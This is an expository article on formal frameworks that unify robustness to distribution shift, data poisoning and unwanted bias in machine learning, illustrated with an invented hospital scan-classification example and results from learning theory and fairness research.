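# Formal frameworks unifying robustness to distribution shift, data poisoning and unwanted bias

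## Three ways that training data can mislead a learner

Distribution shift, data poisoning and unwanted bias are three ways in which a machine-learning model can fail because of the data it learned from. Under distribution shift, the people, images or texts the model is used on differ from those in its training data. In data poisoning, someone tampers with the training data to change the model. Unwanted bias means that the model makes systematically worse errors or decisions for some group of people. Separate research communities study these failures and make different assumptions about who or what causes them. In all three, however, the training data misrepresent what people will later judge the model on, and several formal frameworks use this shared structure to treat two or all three problems at once. The frameworks share definitions from statistics and learning theory, and a small invented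 example can illustrate most of them.

### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives pairs (x, y) of an input and its label, such as a chest scan and the word "sick" or "healthy". It returns a rule h that predicts the label of a new input. A loss function scores each prediction. For classification the usual choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A distribution P assigns a probability to every possible pair, and the average 0–1 loss over the whole of P is the rule's risk:

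R(h) = P(h(X) ≠ Y)

Nobody can compute the risk directly, because nobody has the distribution, only a sample from it. The standard substitute is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the rule with the lowest average loss on the n training examples:

minimise over h: (1/n) Σ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

ERM is justified when the training examples are drawn independently from the distribution on which the rule will be used. With enough examples, every candidate rule's average loss is close to its risk, so the rule with the lowest average loss cannot be much worse than the best candidate. Diochnos (2026) writes in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that it is typical to assume the distribution does not change between training and deployment, and that rigorous guarantees usually depend on this assumption.

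### An invented hospital

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to detect a lung disease from 10,000 scans, 9,000 from a majority group of patients and 1,000 from a minority group. In both groups, 20% of patients have the disease. Staff scanned 95% of the sick patients on a portable machine, because most were too ill to walk to the fixed one, but only 5% of the healthy patients. The portable machine leaves a small mark in the corner of each image. Before training, one contributor altered 100 of the records.

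The developers can choose among four rules. The mark rule predicts "sick" whenever the mark is present. The split mark rule does the same for the majority group but predicts "healthy" for every minority patient. The two tissue rules classify scans by the lung itself. The majority tissue rule errs on 4% of majority scans and 30% of minority scans, and the even tissue rule errs on 7% of each group. The last column of the table describes a second hospital, which sends half of all patients to the portable machine whether they are sick or not.

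| Rule | Error on the unaltered records | Error on the altered records | Error at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 5.0% | 6.0% | 50.0% |
| Split mark | 6.5% | 5.5% | 47.0% |
| Majority tissue | 6.6% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Even tissue | 7.0% | 7.8% | 7.0% |

On the unaltered records, ERM picks the mark rule, which misclassifies only the 100 sick patients without a mark and the 400 healthy patients with one. At the second hospital, the same rule does no better than chance. The link between mark and disease is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but not where the classifier will be used.

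If a developer crops the marks out of the images, the two tissue rules remain. ERM picks the majority tissue rule because its average error is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 30% = 6.6%, just under the other rule's 7%. Compared with that rule, it is three points more accurate on the majority and twenty-three points less accurate on the minority. Nobody tampered with the data, and a larger sample in the same proportions would give the same result, because the bias comes from how the average weights the two groups.

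The contributor targeted only the minority patients. Of their scans, 230 carry the mark, 190 from sick patients and 40 from healthy ones. The contributor relabelled 100 of the 190 as healthy, leaving 90 marked scans labelled sick and 140 labelled healthy. With the marks still in the images, ERM now selects the split mark rule, which has an error of 5.5% on the altered labels, against 6.0% for the alternative. The hospital gets a model that classifies every minority patient as healthy. Measured against the true labels, the overall error has risen only from 5.0% to 6.5%, which a routine accuracy check could easily miss.

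This damage depended more on which records were chosen than on how many. If a faulty process flips each label independently with probability ε, a rule with risk R(h) will disagree with the noisy labels at rate ε + (1 − 2ε)R(h), a result that Diochnos credits to Angluin and Laird. Such noise shrinks the differences between rules but keeps their order. At ε = 1%, the four rules would show errors of about 5.9%, 7.4%, 7.5% and 7.9%, and the mark rule would still have the lowest error.

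### From the clean distribution to the test distribution

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, set out the path from data to verdict as a chain. With the learner's own step written in, it looks like this:

```
P0 --corruption--> P_train --sampling--> N examples --training--> model, judged on P_test
```

P0 is the clean distribution, which the training data would have followed without corruption. P_train is the distribution after corruption, and P_test is the test distribution. Data poisoning makes P_train differ from P0, and distribution shift makes P_test differ from P0. Overfitting arises at the sampling step, when the N training examples poorly represent the distribution they were drawn from. This is a standard statistical problem, and a large enough sample fixes it.

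In the hospital example, the "clean" distribution P0 is only the distribution of the records before the contributor altered them, so it includes the portable machine's marks and the nine-to-one imbalance. The spurious correlation is therefore part of P0, and it becomes a fault only when P_test lacks it.

It also matters whether an error occurs before or after the learner's decision, a distinction that Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) draw in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*. Corruption occurs before the decision, so the learner can try to undo it, but the learner can only prepare for a shift because it occurs afterwards.

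Unwanted bias does not correspond to any single arrow in the chain. A learner will choose the majority tissue rule even if P0, P_train and P_test are identical and the sample is infinite. Bias can also enter along the chain, as it did when the contributor targeted minority records, or as it would if a second hospital served mostly minority patients. To account for bias, a framework has to evaluate the model on a distribution that gives the minority more weight, or add a fairness requirement to the risk.

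### Kinds of shift

Training data are useless if P_test can be anything, so researchers name kinds of shift by what stays fixed. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, formally defines the two most popular assumptions, covariate shift and label shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. Under label shift, also known as prior probability shift or target shift, the mix of labels changes but the distribution of inputs given the label stays the same. An epidemic that doubled the share of sick patients without changing how a sick lung looks would be a label shift. Under concept shift, the inputs keep their distribution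 but their correct labels change, as when doctors redefine a disease.

Tasche also analyses combinations of shifts. A label shift followed by a covariate shift multiplies the probability of each pair (x, y) by one factor that depends only on x and another that depends only on y. Every shift of this product form arises from such a sequence.

The second hospital fits none of these descriptions, at least for a learner that sees only the mark. The chance of disease given a mark falls from 83% to 20%, which rules out covariate shift. The chance of a mark given disease falls from 95% to 50%, which rules out label shift. Nor will a combination do:

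| Patients | Share at the first hospital (P0) | Share at the second hospital (P_test) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, mark | 19% | 10% | 0.53 |
| Sick, no mark | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| Healthy, mark | 4% | 40% | 10 |
| Healthy, no mark | 76% | 40% | 0.53 |

The factors cannot all be written as a mark factor times a disease factor, because that would require 0.53 × 0.53 to equal 10 × 10.

What does stay fixed is the content of each row. Sick patients with a mark look alike at both hospitals, and only their share changes. This is subpopulation shift, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write as a change of weights in a mixture of groups g:

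P0 = Σ α_g P_g  and  P_test = Σ β_g P_g

Their account of spurious correlation explains the fall from 83% to 20%. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of disease given a mark is the base rate of disease times P(mark | sick) / P(mark). At the first hospital, that is 0.20 × 0.95 / 0.23, or 83%. At the second, P(mark | sick) / P(mark) is 1, so the chance is just the base rate, 20%.

Real datasets can be as lopsided as the invented one. One chest X-ray collection in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues has 338,134 training images. The largest group makes up 88.5% of them, the smallest has 574 images, and the collection also contains a spurious correlation. Researchers use CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to test hair-colour classifiers. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports that blond men make up 1% of the data and blond women 14%. A classifier can therefore use gender as a stand-in for hair colour.

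### Two distances between distributions

Guarantees usually hold for every distribution within some distance of a reference. Two distances do most of the work.

Total variation distance adds up the differences in probability and halves the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

For the two hospitals, the differences in the table of shares are 9, 9, 36 and 36 points, so the distance is 0.45. This means that 45% of one hospital's patients would have to change rows to match the other hospital's shares. No rule's 0–1 risk can differ by more than 0.45 between the hospitals. The mark rule's risk rises by that full amount, from 5% to 50%, while the tissue rules' risks do not change, assuming that lungs look the same on either machine. The distance depends only on the two distributions, so it cannot distinguish fragile rules from sturdy ones. Vepakomma warns in *Robustness in train and test time* that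 bounds of this kind are often so large that they are nearly vacuous. For example, photographs of dogs in forests and of dogs on roads are very far apart, mostly because of pixels that have nothing to do with dogs.

Wasserstein distance takes account of how far each example has to move. A coupling is a plan that pairs the examples of P with those of Q, and c is the cost of turning one example into another. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

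W₁(P, Q) = minimum over couplings of E[c(z, z′)]

Suppose one set of two scans has brightness 10 and 20, and another has brightness 12 and 22. Pairing 10 with 12 and 20 with 22 gives an average difference of 2, while the other pairing gives 10. W₁ is the smallest achievable average, so it is 2. But total variation is at its maximum of 1, because no brightness value appears in both sets.

Total variation can also be small when Wasserstein distance is large. If a typing error raises the brightness of one scan in 100 by 1,000 units, total variation is 0.01 and W₁ is 10. Total variation therefore suits data in which a few records may have changed arbitrarily, and Wasserstein distance suits data in which many records have each changed slightly. Li and colleagues use both, modelling corruption as a fraction ε of arbitrary records and bounding the shift at test time with a Wasserstein-1 ball. The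 two distances share one formula but weight changes differently. Total variation counts any change as 1, however large, while W₁ counts each change by its size.

### Kinds of corruption

Models of corruption differ in what the corrupter may do and how much the corrupter knows. The oldest in common use is Huber contamination. The corrupter picks a distribution Q, and the training examples are independent draws from a mixture:

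P_train = (1 − ε)P0 + εQ

The corrupter has no access to the sample and can only mix in examples from another distribution. The number of corrupted examples equals εN only on average, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out, so a given sample may contain more.

Leslie Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) describes how it corrupts a sample. First, a clean sample is drawn from the data distribution, and each example is marked independently with probability ε. An adversary who knows the learning algorithm, the distribution and the clean sample can then change the input, group and label of the marked examples in any way, but cannot change the unmarked ones.

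Under strong contamination, the adversary inspects the whole clean sample, picks any ε fraction of the examples, and replaces them with anything. Learning theorists call this model nasty noise. Diochnos uses "poisoning" only for cases like this one, in which the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. Konstantinov and Lampert use malicious noise to model deliberate attacks too.

The hospital's contributor could choose which records to corrupt, as strong contamination allows, and the attack depended on that choice. It needed more "healthy" than "sick" labels among the minority's marked scans, which began with 40 "healthy" and 190 "sick". A contributor who can pick records needs to relabel only 76. Under malicious noise at ε = 1%, the coin selects about 100 records, most of them from healthy majority patients. Even if the contributor rewrites all 100 as marked scans of healthy minority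 patients, there are only about 140 "healthy" labels against 188 "sick" ones, and the attack fails. It would take about 148 records, roughly twice as many, because relabelling a "sick" record removes a "sick" label and adds a "healthy" one, whereas fabricating a record only adds a "healthy" one.

The same factor of 2 appears in a general theorem. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies how to tell which of two known distributions produced a corrupted sample. It compares Huber contamination with total variation contamination, in which P_train may be any distribution within total variation ε of P0. Up to a constant factor, total variation contamination at rate ε requires no more samples than Huber contamination at rate 2ε, and the 2 cannot be reduced in general. The paper also shows that even a tiny increase in ε can sometimes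 multiply the required sample size by a polynomial factor, so doubling ε is not always harmless.

Keeping the training set secret from an adversary looks like a weak defence for a developer who can gather more data. Secrecy does help with some tasks. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) shows that deciding whether a high-dimensional bell-shaped distribution is centred on zero takes strictly fewer samples when the adversary must choose its corruptions before seeing the data, although this advantage seems to disappear for algorithms that run in reasonable time. For estimating the centre, an adversary is equally strong whether or not it sees the data. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) then shows that the advantage of secrecy is limited for every statistical task. An algorithm that withstands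 an adversary who cannot see the data will also withstand one who can, if it collects a polynomially larger sample and runs on a random part of it.

Kearns and Li proved that once malicious noise reaches the rate r/(1 + r), no algorithm can guarantee an error below r, however much data it has. Diochnos gives a short proof. Suppose that one rare kind of scan has probability r and that two candidate rules disagree only about its label. The adversary replaces every example it can corrupt with that scan and the wrong label. At the critical rate, the scan appears equally often with each label, so the training data look the same whichever rule is correct. To guarantee an error below 5%, for example, the corruption rate must be below about 4.8%.

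### Measuring unequal treatment

Konstantinov and Lampert adopt two fairness criteria, which compare how often a classifier gives a positive answer, h(X) = 1, in two groups. Here G is the patient's group and a positive answer means "sick".

Demographic parity gap = |P(h(X) = 1 | G = majority) − P(h(X) = 1 | G = minority)|

Equal opportunity gap = |P(h(X) = 1 | Y = 1, G = majority) − P(h(X) = 1 | Y = 1, G = minority)|

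The demographic parity gap compares how often each group receives a positive answer, whether or not the answer is correct. The equal opportunity gap compares true positive rates, which in the hospital are the chances that a sick patient in each group is correctly diagnosed.

Worst-group accuracy takes a list of groups and reports the lowest accuracy on it:

WGA(h) = minimum over g of P_g(h(X) = Y)

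The next table applies these measures to the four rules, using the true labels at the first hospital.

| Rule | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Worst-group accuracy, by patient group | Worst-group accuracy, by disease and mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| Split mark | 0.23 | 0.95 | 80% | 0% |
| Majority tissue | 0.04 | 0.55 | 70% | 89.5% |
| Even tissue | 0 | 0 | 93% | 90% |

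The majority tissue rule shows how much the two gaps can differ. Suppose it catches 95% of the sick patients in the majority group but only 40% in the minority group, where it also raises 180 false alarms among 800 healthy patients. It then flags 22% of the majority and 26% of the minority. These rates are close because the false alarms in the minority group offset the missed diagnoses.

The mark rule has no fairness gap of either kind and is 95% accurate in both patient groups, but it is still the worst of the four at the second hospital. Only the last column shows this, because only its groups separate sick patients with a mark from sick patients without one. Worst-group accuracy can expose such a weakness only if someone thinks of the right groups in advance.

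With a suitable list, the measure connects fairness to distribution shift. A weighted average of group risks is never higher than the highest of them, so the worst reweighting puts all the weight on the group with the highest risk. Preparing for every subpopulation shift therefore means minimising the risk of the worst group. Yang and colleagues note that when the groups are demographic, this is also a standard fairness goal, minimax fairness. In their benchmark of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, they also found that worst-group accuracy trades off against other measures, including worst-case precision, which is the lowest share of correct predictions for any predicted class.

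## The case for studying the three problems separately

Researchers studying distribution shift, data poisoning and unwanted bias have made different assumptions to suit each problem. Some of those assumptions conflict, and any framework that covers all three problems has to deal with the conflicts.

### Where each field began

In 1964 Peter Huber asked how to estimate the centre of a bell-shaped distribution under what is now called Huber contamination. A few gross errors can badly distort the average, so Huber looked for the estimator with the lowest variance under the worst contamination. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber's paper with the first general mathematical definitions of a model that is only approximately valid.

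Computer scientists came to study corrupted data through a different problem, learning logical rules from examples. Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, studied algorithms that learn such rules and extended them to tolerate a certain rate of errors. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, developed this into a general theory. They measured success by the highest rate of malicious errors at which some algorithm still reaches the required accuracy.

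*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quinonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008) treats dataset shift, another name for distribution shift, as a common problem in predictive modelling. Research on this problem doesn't need to assume errors in the data or an adversary. A model succeeds if it has low error on the test distribution.

Work on discriminatory classifiers started from civil rights law. *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) showed that deleting a protected attribute such as ethnicity does not guarantee fair treatment when other background knowledge is available. A bank that never looks at ethnicity can still discriminate by postcode if different groups live in different districts, a practice known as redlining. *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) looked for discrimination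 in past decisions and in classifiers that had learned from them. It judged a classifier by how its decisions treated a group, which the error rate does not measure.

The fields still work largely apart. Awasthi, Balakrishnan and Vijayaraghavan (2022) observe in *Understanding Simultaneous Train and Test Robustness* that researchers had mostly developed their models of poisoning, covariate shift and adversarial examples in isolation. In a more recent survey, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) find a similar gap between research on backdoor attacks and research on spurious correlations, and they cite only three works that connect the two. Yet the two problems are nearly identical in formal terms. In a backdoor attack, a poisoner adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images and gives them all one label. The trained model then predicts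 that label whenever the patch appears. Because the patch has nothing to do with the label in the real world, the attacker has planted a spurious correlation, much like the one between mark and disease in the hospital example.

The link they describe covers only poisoning with a trigger. The hospital's contributor planted none and simply relabelled scans that already carried the mark.

### Attackers adapt to the learner

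An attacker who poisons data can study a learning algorithm and choose the corruption that harms it most. In Kearns and Li's model, the attacker also sees the algorithm's current internal state and has unlimited computing power. By contrast, the distribution shift caused by ageing scanners and the bias in past hiring decisions do not respond to the algorithm.

Preparing for a malicious opponent is needlessly restrictive if none exists. To guarantee an error below 5% against malicious noise, a learner needs a corruption rate below about 4.8%. If labels flip at random instead, the best rule still has the lowest observed error, given enough data, at any corruption rate below 50%, which is roughly ten times the malicious limit.

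Kearns and Li, however, considered accidental errors as well as attacks. Their examples include an occasionally faulty teacher, unreliable communication equipment and hardware errors. They saw little justification for assuming that such errors take a convenient form. Their results also hold when the adversary may alter a fixed fraction of the whole sample, which covers bursts of errors from a machine that malfunctions repeatedly. An algorithm that withstands every adversary at a given error rate also withstands accidental errors at that rate.

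Awasthi and colleagues show that a common model is possible. They define a single notion of robustness that covers corruption at both training time and test time and works with several distances, including total variation and Wasserstein. They also give efficient algorithms for regression, classification and mean estimation.

A worst-case model can be too pessimistic to use. Suppose a developer treats the first hospital's records as a corrupted sample from the second hospital. The total variation distance between them is 0.45, so the corruption rate would be 45%. By Kearns and Li's bound, once the rate reaches one third, no algorithm can guarantee an error below 50%, which is the error of a coin toss. Yet the even tissue rule errs on only 7% of patients at either hospital. The guarantee fails because the adversarial model leaves out the fact that a sick lung looks the same on both machines.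 The argument from adaptation still allows a common model, but that model must be able to include such facts as well as a limit on corruption.

### An accurate record can be the wrong target

Poisoning research assumes that there is a clean distribution worth recovering. At the hospital, a doctor could re-examine the 100 relabelled scans and restore the correct labels. But data that record unjust past decisions may be misleading even if every entry is correct.

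*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of predicting which offenders will reoffend. The available data record arrests, and police may be much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of each group reoffend, and that police arrest half of the reoffenders in one group but only a quarter in the other. The recorded rates will be 10% and 5%, even if every arrest is recorded correctly. A model that predicts arrests accurately will rate the first group as twice as risky.

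Nobody can simply look up the true rates. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, therefore separate the "construct space", which holds the qualities a decision should depend on, from the "observed space", which holds the measurements. In college admissions, an applicant's perseverance belongs to the construct space and a survey score for perseverance to the observed space. Because the construct space is unobservable, anyone who wants a guarantee has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues formalise two assumptions:

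- **"What you see is what you get"**: distances between people in the observed space match those in the construct space, up to a small error.
- **"We're all equal"**: all groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space, as measured by Wasserstein distance.

Someone who holds the first view accepts the arrest rates of 10% and 5% as real, while someone who holds the second attributes the difference to policing. More arrest records will not settle the dispute, because both views fit them. The dispute is also not purely factual. Friedler and colleagues point out that someone may think the groups really do differ and still choose to treat them as equal, because they think the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control. The mathematics is the same whether equality is a belief about the facts or a choice. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) likewise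 holds that what counts as bias depends on a prior system of beliefs, and reports little consensus on how to classify bias.

Friedler and colleagues also supply the best reply, because they give a guarantee for each assumption. If measurements can be trusted, a rule that treats people with similar measurements similarly will also treat people with similar qualities similarly. This requires graded decisions, since a yes-or-no cut-off always separates some nearly identical applicants. If all groups are equal, a rule that gives every group nearly the same spread of decisions is non-discriminatory by their definition. But a rule can produce unfair decisions when its assumption is wrong. If the groups really differ, equalising decisions between them gives the more able group worse decisions than less skilled members of the other group receive.

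Once someone has chosen an assumption, the gap between the true qualities and the record becomes a form of corruption, and P0 is the distribution without it. Under "what you see is what you get", the arrest records have a corruption rate of zero. Under the invented true rates, 10% of the labels are wrong in the heavily policed group and 15% in the other. "We're all equal" alone cannot produce these figures, because it requires the true rates to match without fixing their level. A common model can use P0 as a target but cannot derive it from the data. This argument rules out any framework meant to find the fair answer by cleaning the record alone.

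### Some fairness criteria exclude one another

Errors on the clean and test distributions are the same kind of quantity, but fairness gaps are a different kind. A small change in error can hide a large fairness gap, as with the split mark rule. The fairness criteria also conflict with each other.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider a procedure that gives each person a score, meant as the probability of a positive outcome such as having a disease. They ask for three properties:

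1. **Calibration within groups.** Among the members of each group who receive a score v, a fraction v have a positive outcome.
2. **Balance for the negative class.** People with a negative outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
3. **Balance for the positive class.** People with a positive outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

They prove that all three conditions can hold only if the recorded features determine every person's outcome with certainty or the two groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of positive outcomes. Similarly, if a procedure nearly satisfies all three conditions, prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal.

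The conflict doesn't arise at the hospital because 20% of patients in each group are sick. Suppose instead that 40% of minority patients were sick, and that a calibrated classifier gave every patient a score of either 0.6 or 0.1.

| Group | Base rate | Share with score 0.6 | Average score, sick patients | Average score, healthy patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 20% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.15 |
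| Minority | 40% | 60% | 0.55 | 0.30 |

A score of 0.6 means the same thing in both groups, yet healthy minority patients receive twice the average score of healthy majority patients. The proof shows why a better choice of scores cannot help. Calibration forces the average score in a group to equal its base rate b. If healthy patients average x and sick patients average y, then

(1 − b)x + by = b

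Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, so two different base rates give two equations in two unknowns. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

The public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants by their risk of another arrest, had already followed this pattern. Critics found that it wrongly labelled African-American defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. As Kleinberg and colleagues explain, the critics had found a failure of balance and the defenders had confirmed calibration, and both can be right when base rates differ between the groups.

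Better data would not remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the exact probability of a positive outcome is known for every combination of features, so there is no corruption to undo. Somebody still has to give up a criterion; giving up calibration, for example, allows both kinds of balance to hold. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) suggests that this choice might depend on trust in the data. Someone who trusts the observed data can accept equal calibration, which lets outcomes differ between groups whose recorded base rates differ.

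Advocates of a common framework can answer that the fairness criteria have counterparts in research on distribution shift. Liu and colleagues match them by replacing the environment (the hospital, period or other setting that the data come from) with the protected attribute.

| Fairness criterion | What must be equal across groups | Matching problem or requirement under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Risk parity | Average loss | A change in the mix of groups |
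| Test fairness | Chance of a positive outcome at each score | Features whose link to the label is the same in every environment |
| Demographic parity | Rate of positive predictions | Features with the same distribution in every environment |
| Equalised odds | Rate of positive predictions, given the true label | Features with the same distribution in every environment, given the label |

The match is closer for some rows than for others. Training on an unbalanced mix of groups tends to break risk parity, but correcting the mix does not guarantee parity. Liu and colleagues note that the worst group's accuracy often stays below the average even after training aimed at that group.

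The incompatibility theorem also applies to distribution shift, since its two groups can be the patients of two hospitals. If the hospitals have different disease rates and prediction is imperfect, no score that is calibrated at both can also have the same average at both for sick patients and the same average at both for healthy patients. Researchers who study only distribution shift must therefore choose among the same criteria, and separating the fields would not make it possible to meet them all.

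### Each problem offers different side information

Training data alone may not reveal which problem a developer has. After the contributor's attack, the minority's marked scans include 90 labeled "sick" and 140 labeled "healthy". A learner that sees only the mark, the group and the label would see the same counts if there had been no attack and many healthy minority patients had used the portable machine. "Healthy" would then be the better prediction for a marked minority patient, but after an attack it would be the worse one, so no procedure can get both cases right from the same counts.

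Each field relies on a different kind of extra information to settle such questions. A defender against poisoning may have a few trusted labels. For example, if a doctor re-read a random 20 of the 140 "healthy" scans, about 14 would turn out to come from sick patients. Group labels would help more with fairness, because they would reveal the majority tissue rule's 30% error on minority patients. They would not reveal the mark rule, and the developer needs data from a second environment to detect it.

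Developers often lack this information. Farnadi, Liao and Creager (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, list missing demographic data among the main obstacles to fair machine learning. Liu and colleagues describe several substitutes that researchers have developed. Just Train Twice trains a simple model by ERM, finds the examples it misclassifies, and gives them more weight when training a second model. Heterogeneous Risk Minimisation looks for stable features when nobody has recorded which environment each example came from.

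These substitutes replace information with assumptions. Just Train Twice works if the misclassified examples come from neglected groups, but if an attacker planted them, the second model will learn the attack more thoroughly. So no single procedure can handle all three problems using only the training data, though a common model could still take side information as an input. Trusted labels narrow the possibilities for P0, data from a second hospital narrow those for P_test, and group labels let the developer measure and limit the error in each group.

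## Corruption as a random transformation of the data

The chain from P0 to the trained model begins with an arrow marked "corruption". *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems* (Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson, 2023) defines this corruption mathematically, in a precise form that covers label noise, distribution shift and biased records. The final version appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

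Their tool is the Markov kernel, a rule κ that assigns to each example z = (x, y) a probability distribution over the examples that may replace it. If κ(z → z′) is the probability that z becomes z′, the corrupted distribution is

P_train(z′) = Σ P0(z) κ(z → z′), summing over z

The hospital's contributor relabelled 100 of the 190 marked scans from sick minority patients. A kernel that relabels each of those 190 records "healthy" with probability 10/19, and leaves all other records unchanged, produces the same proportions on average.

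Iacovissi and colleagues train on the corrupted distribution and evaluate the model on the clean one, so in their framework P_test equals P0. Distribution shift therefore also counts as corruption. A developer who trains at the first hospital for use at the second would treat the second hospital's patients as the clean distribution and the first hospital's records as a corrupted version of them. The first hospital's records were not actually produced by corrupting the second's data, but the mathematics depends only on the two distributions.

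Their worked example is again the gap between reoffending and arrest. Surveys suggest that police arrest black Americans for drug offences at more than twice the rate of white Americans, even though white Americans use or sell drugs at least as often. The kernel changes "reoffended" to "not rearrested" for 1 in 10 black reoffenders and 1 in 5 white ones, and never changes a label in the other direction. If half of each group reoffends, the recorded rates are 45% for black people and 40% for white people.

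The paper's general definition of corruption is even broader, covering any change to a learning problem's loss, model class (the set of candidate rules) or distribution. It therefore includes the common practice of replacing the 0–1 loss with one that is easier to optimise. The theorems below, however, concern corruptions that change the distribution through a kernel.

### What a corruption depends on and what it changes

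Earlier taxonomies sorted shifts by what stays fixed, as the definitions of covariate shift and label shift do. Iacovissi and colleagues instead sort kernels by what they depend on and what they change. A kernel can depend on the input, the label or both, and can change the input, the label or both, which gives nine types. The table lists some familiar problems by type.

| Problem | The kernel depends on | The kernel changes |
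|---|---|---|
| Attribute noise, such as blur or missing values | Input | Input |
| Class-conditional label noise | Label | Label |
| Label noise whose rate varies with input and label | Both | Label |
| Style transfer, where the label determines the new appearance | Label | Input |
| Adversarial noise added to inputs | Both | Input |

The rearrest example and the contributor's attack belong in the third row. Random label noise belongs in the second row, as the special case in which both labels flip at the same rate. The paper's table lists it as a kernel that depends on nothing, but such a kernel would replace every label with a random one and destroy any link between label and input. The paper's later calculation uses the label-to-label version.

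Covariate shift and label shift can each correspond to several types of corruption, because their definitions specify what stays fixed but not how the rest changes. Iacovissi and colleagues therefore assign each a range of types. Label shift ranges from a kernel that depends on the label and changes only the label to a pair of kernels, one changing the input based on the label and the other changing the label based on both the input and the label. Covariate shift has a similar range, starting from a kernel on inputs alone.

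Suppose an epidemic raises the share of sick patients from 20% to 40%. A kernel can describe this by changing the mix of labels before a lung scan is sampled for each label. If the same kernel acted on finished records, it would write "sick" on scans of healthy lungs, producing label noise. Covariate shift has the same problem, since changing a scan without updating its label usually alters the chance of disease given the scan.

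The paper builds a corruption of whole examples by pairing a kernel that changes the input with one that changes the label. Both kernels act simultaneously on the original example, and their changes are independent given that example. Three possible kernels for the input and three for the label make nine pairs. The paper excludes two pairs, one because both kernels would ignore the input and the other because both would ignore the label. It calls the remaining seven "one-step" corruptions.

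Many realistic attacks are not among the seven. A backdoor attacker who picks 1% of images at random adds the patch and changes the label on the same images, so the two changes are not independent. The changes in Huber contamination are usually dependent too, because it replaces input and label together. Both attacks are still Markov kernels, and Iacovissi and colleagues class them as "non-factorised" corruptions, along with everything else that does not split into a one-step pair.

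### What "exhaustive" means here

The paper proves that no one-step corruption exists outside the seven pairs by listing the pairs and checking each. It also proves that the seven pairs and the residual class are together exhaustive, meaning that for any clean distribution and any corrupted distribution, some kernel in the taxonomy turns the clean one into the corrupted one.

The proof of the second statement uses couplings, the plans for pairing examples that define Wasserstein distance. A coupling specifies how much probability moves from each z to each z′. Dividing the amounts that leave z by the total probability of z gives a kernel. Since any two distributions have a coupling, there is also a kernel that transforms one into the other.

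Exhaustiveness guarantees only that some kernel turns the original distribution into P_train. A kernel that discards the original example and draws a new one from P_train always does this. It would reproduce the results of the contributor's attack, an epidemic or a policing bias equally well, without describing how any of them changed the data. Many kernels can connect the same two distributions, so exhaustiveness doesn't identify what happened. The more useful results start from a kernel that the developer already knows.

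### Moving the corruption into the loss

Suppose the learner may choose any rule in a model class H. Iacovissi and colleagues call the lowest risk available in H the Bayes risk:

BR(H, P) = minimum over h in H of E_P[loss(h(X), Y)]

(Elsewhere the term often means the lowest risk of any rule at all.) Their central lemma says that a rule's average loss on corrupted data equals its average on clean data under a modified loss, in which each clean example is charged the loss it would incur, on average, after corruption:

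E_train[loss(h(X′), Y′)] = E_0[ Σ κ((X, Y) → (x′, y′)) · loss(h(x′), y′) ], summing over (x′, y′)

Both sides of the equality sum the same products in a different order, which doesn't change the result if the loss is bounded. The equality holds for every rule, including the best one, so learning from corrupted data with the original loss is the same problem as learning from clean data with a modified loss.

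When only labels change, the corruption can be written as a change to the loss function alone. If each label flips with probability 0.2, a correct prediction has an expected 0-1 loss of 0.2 and a wrong one has an expected loss of 0.8. The average loss over the distribution is therefore 0.2 + 0.6R(h), where R(h) is the error rate on clean labels. This is Angluin and Laird's formula for random noise.

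If the flip rate varies with the input, so does the modified loss. After the contributor's attack, the loss for a marked, sick minority patient is 10/19, or 0.53, for a correct diagnosis and 0.47 for a missed one. All other losses stay the same. ERM with this modified loss on the unaltered records would choose the split mark rule, as ordinary ERM did on the altered ones. The attack was equivalent to assigning a slightly lower loss to missing the disease in 190 patients than to finding it.

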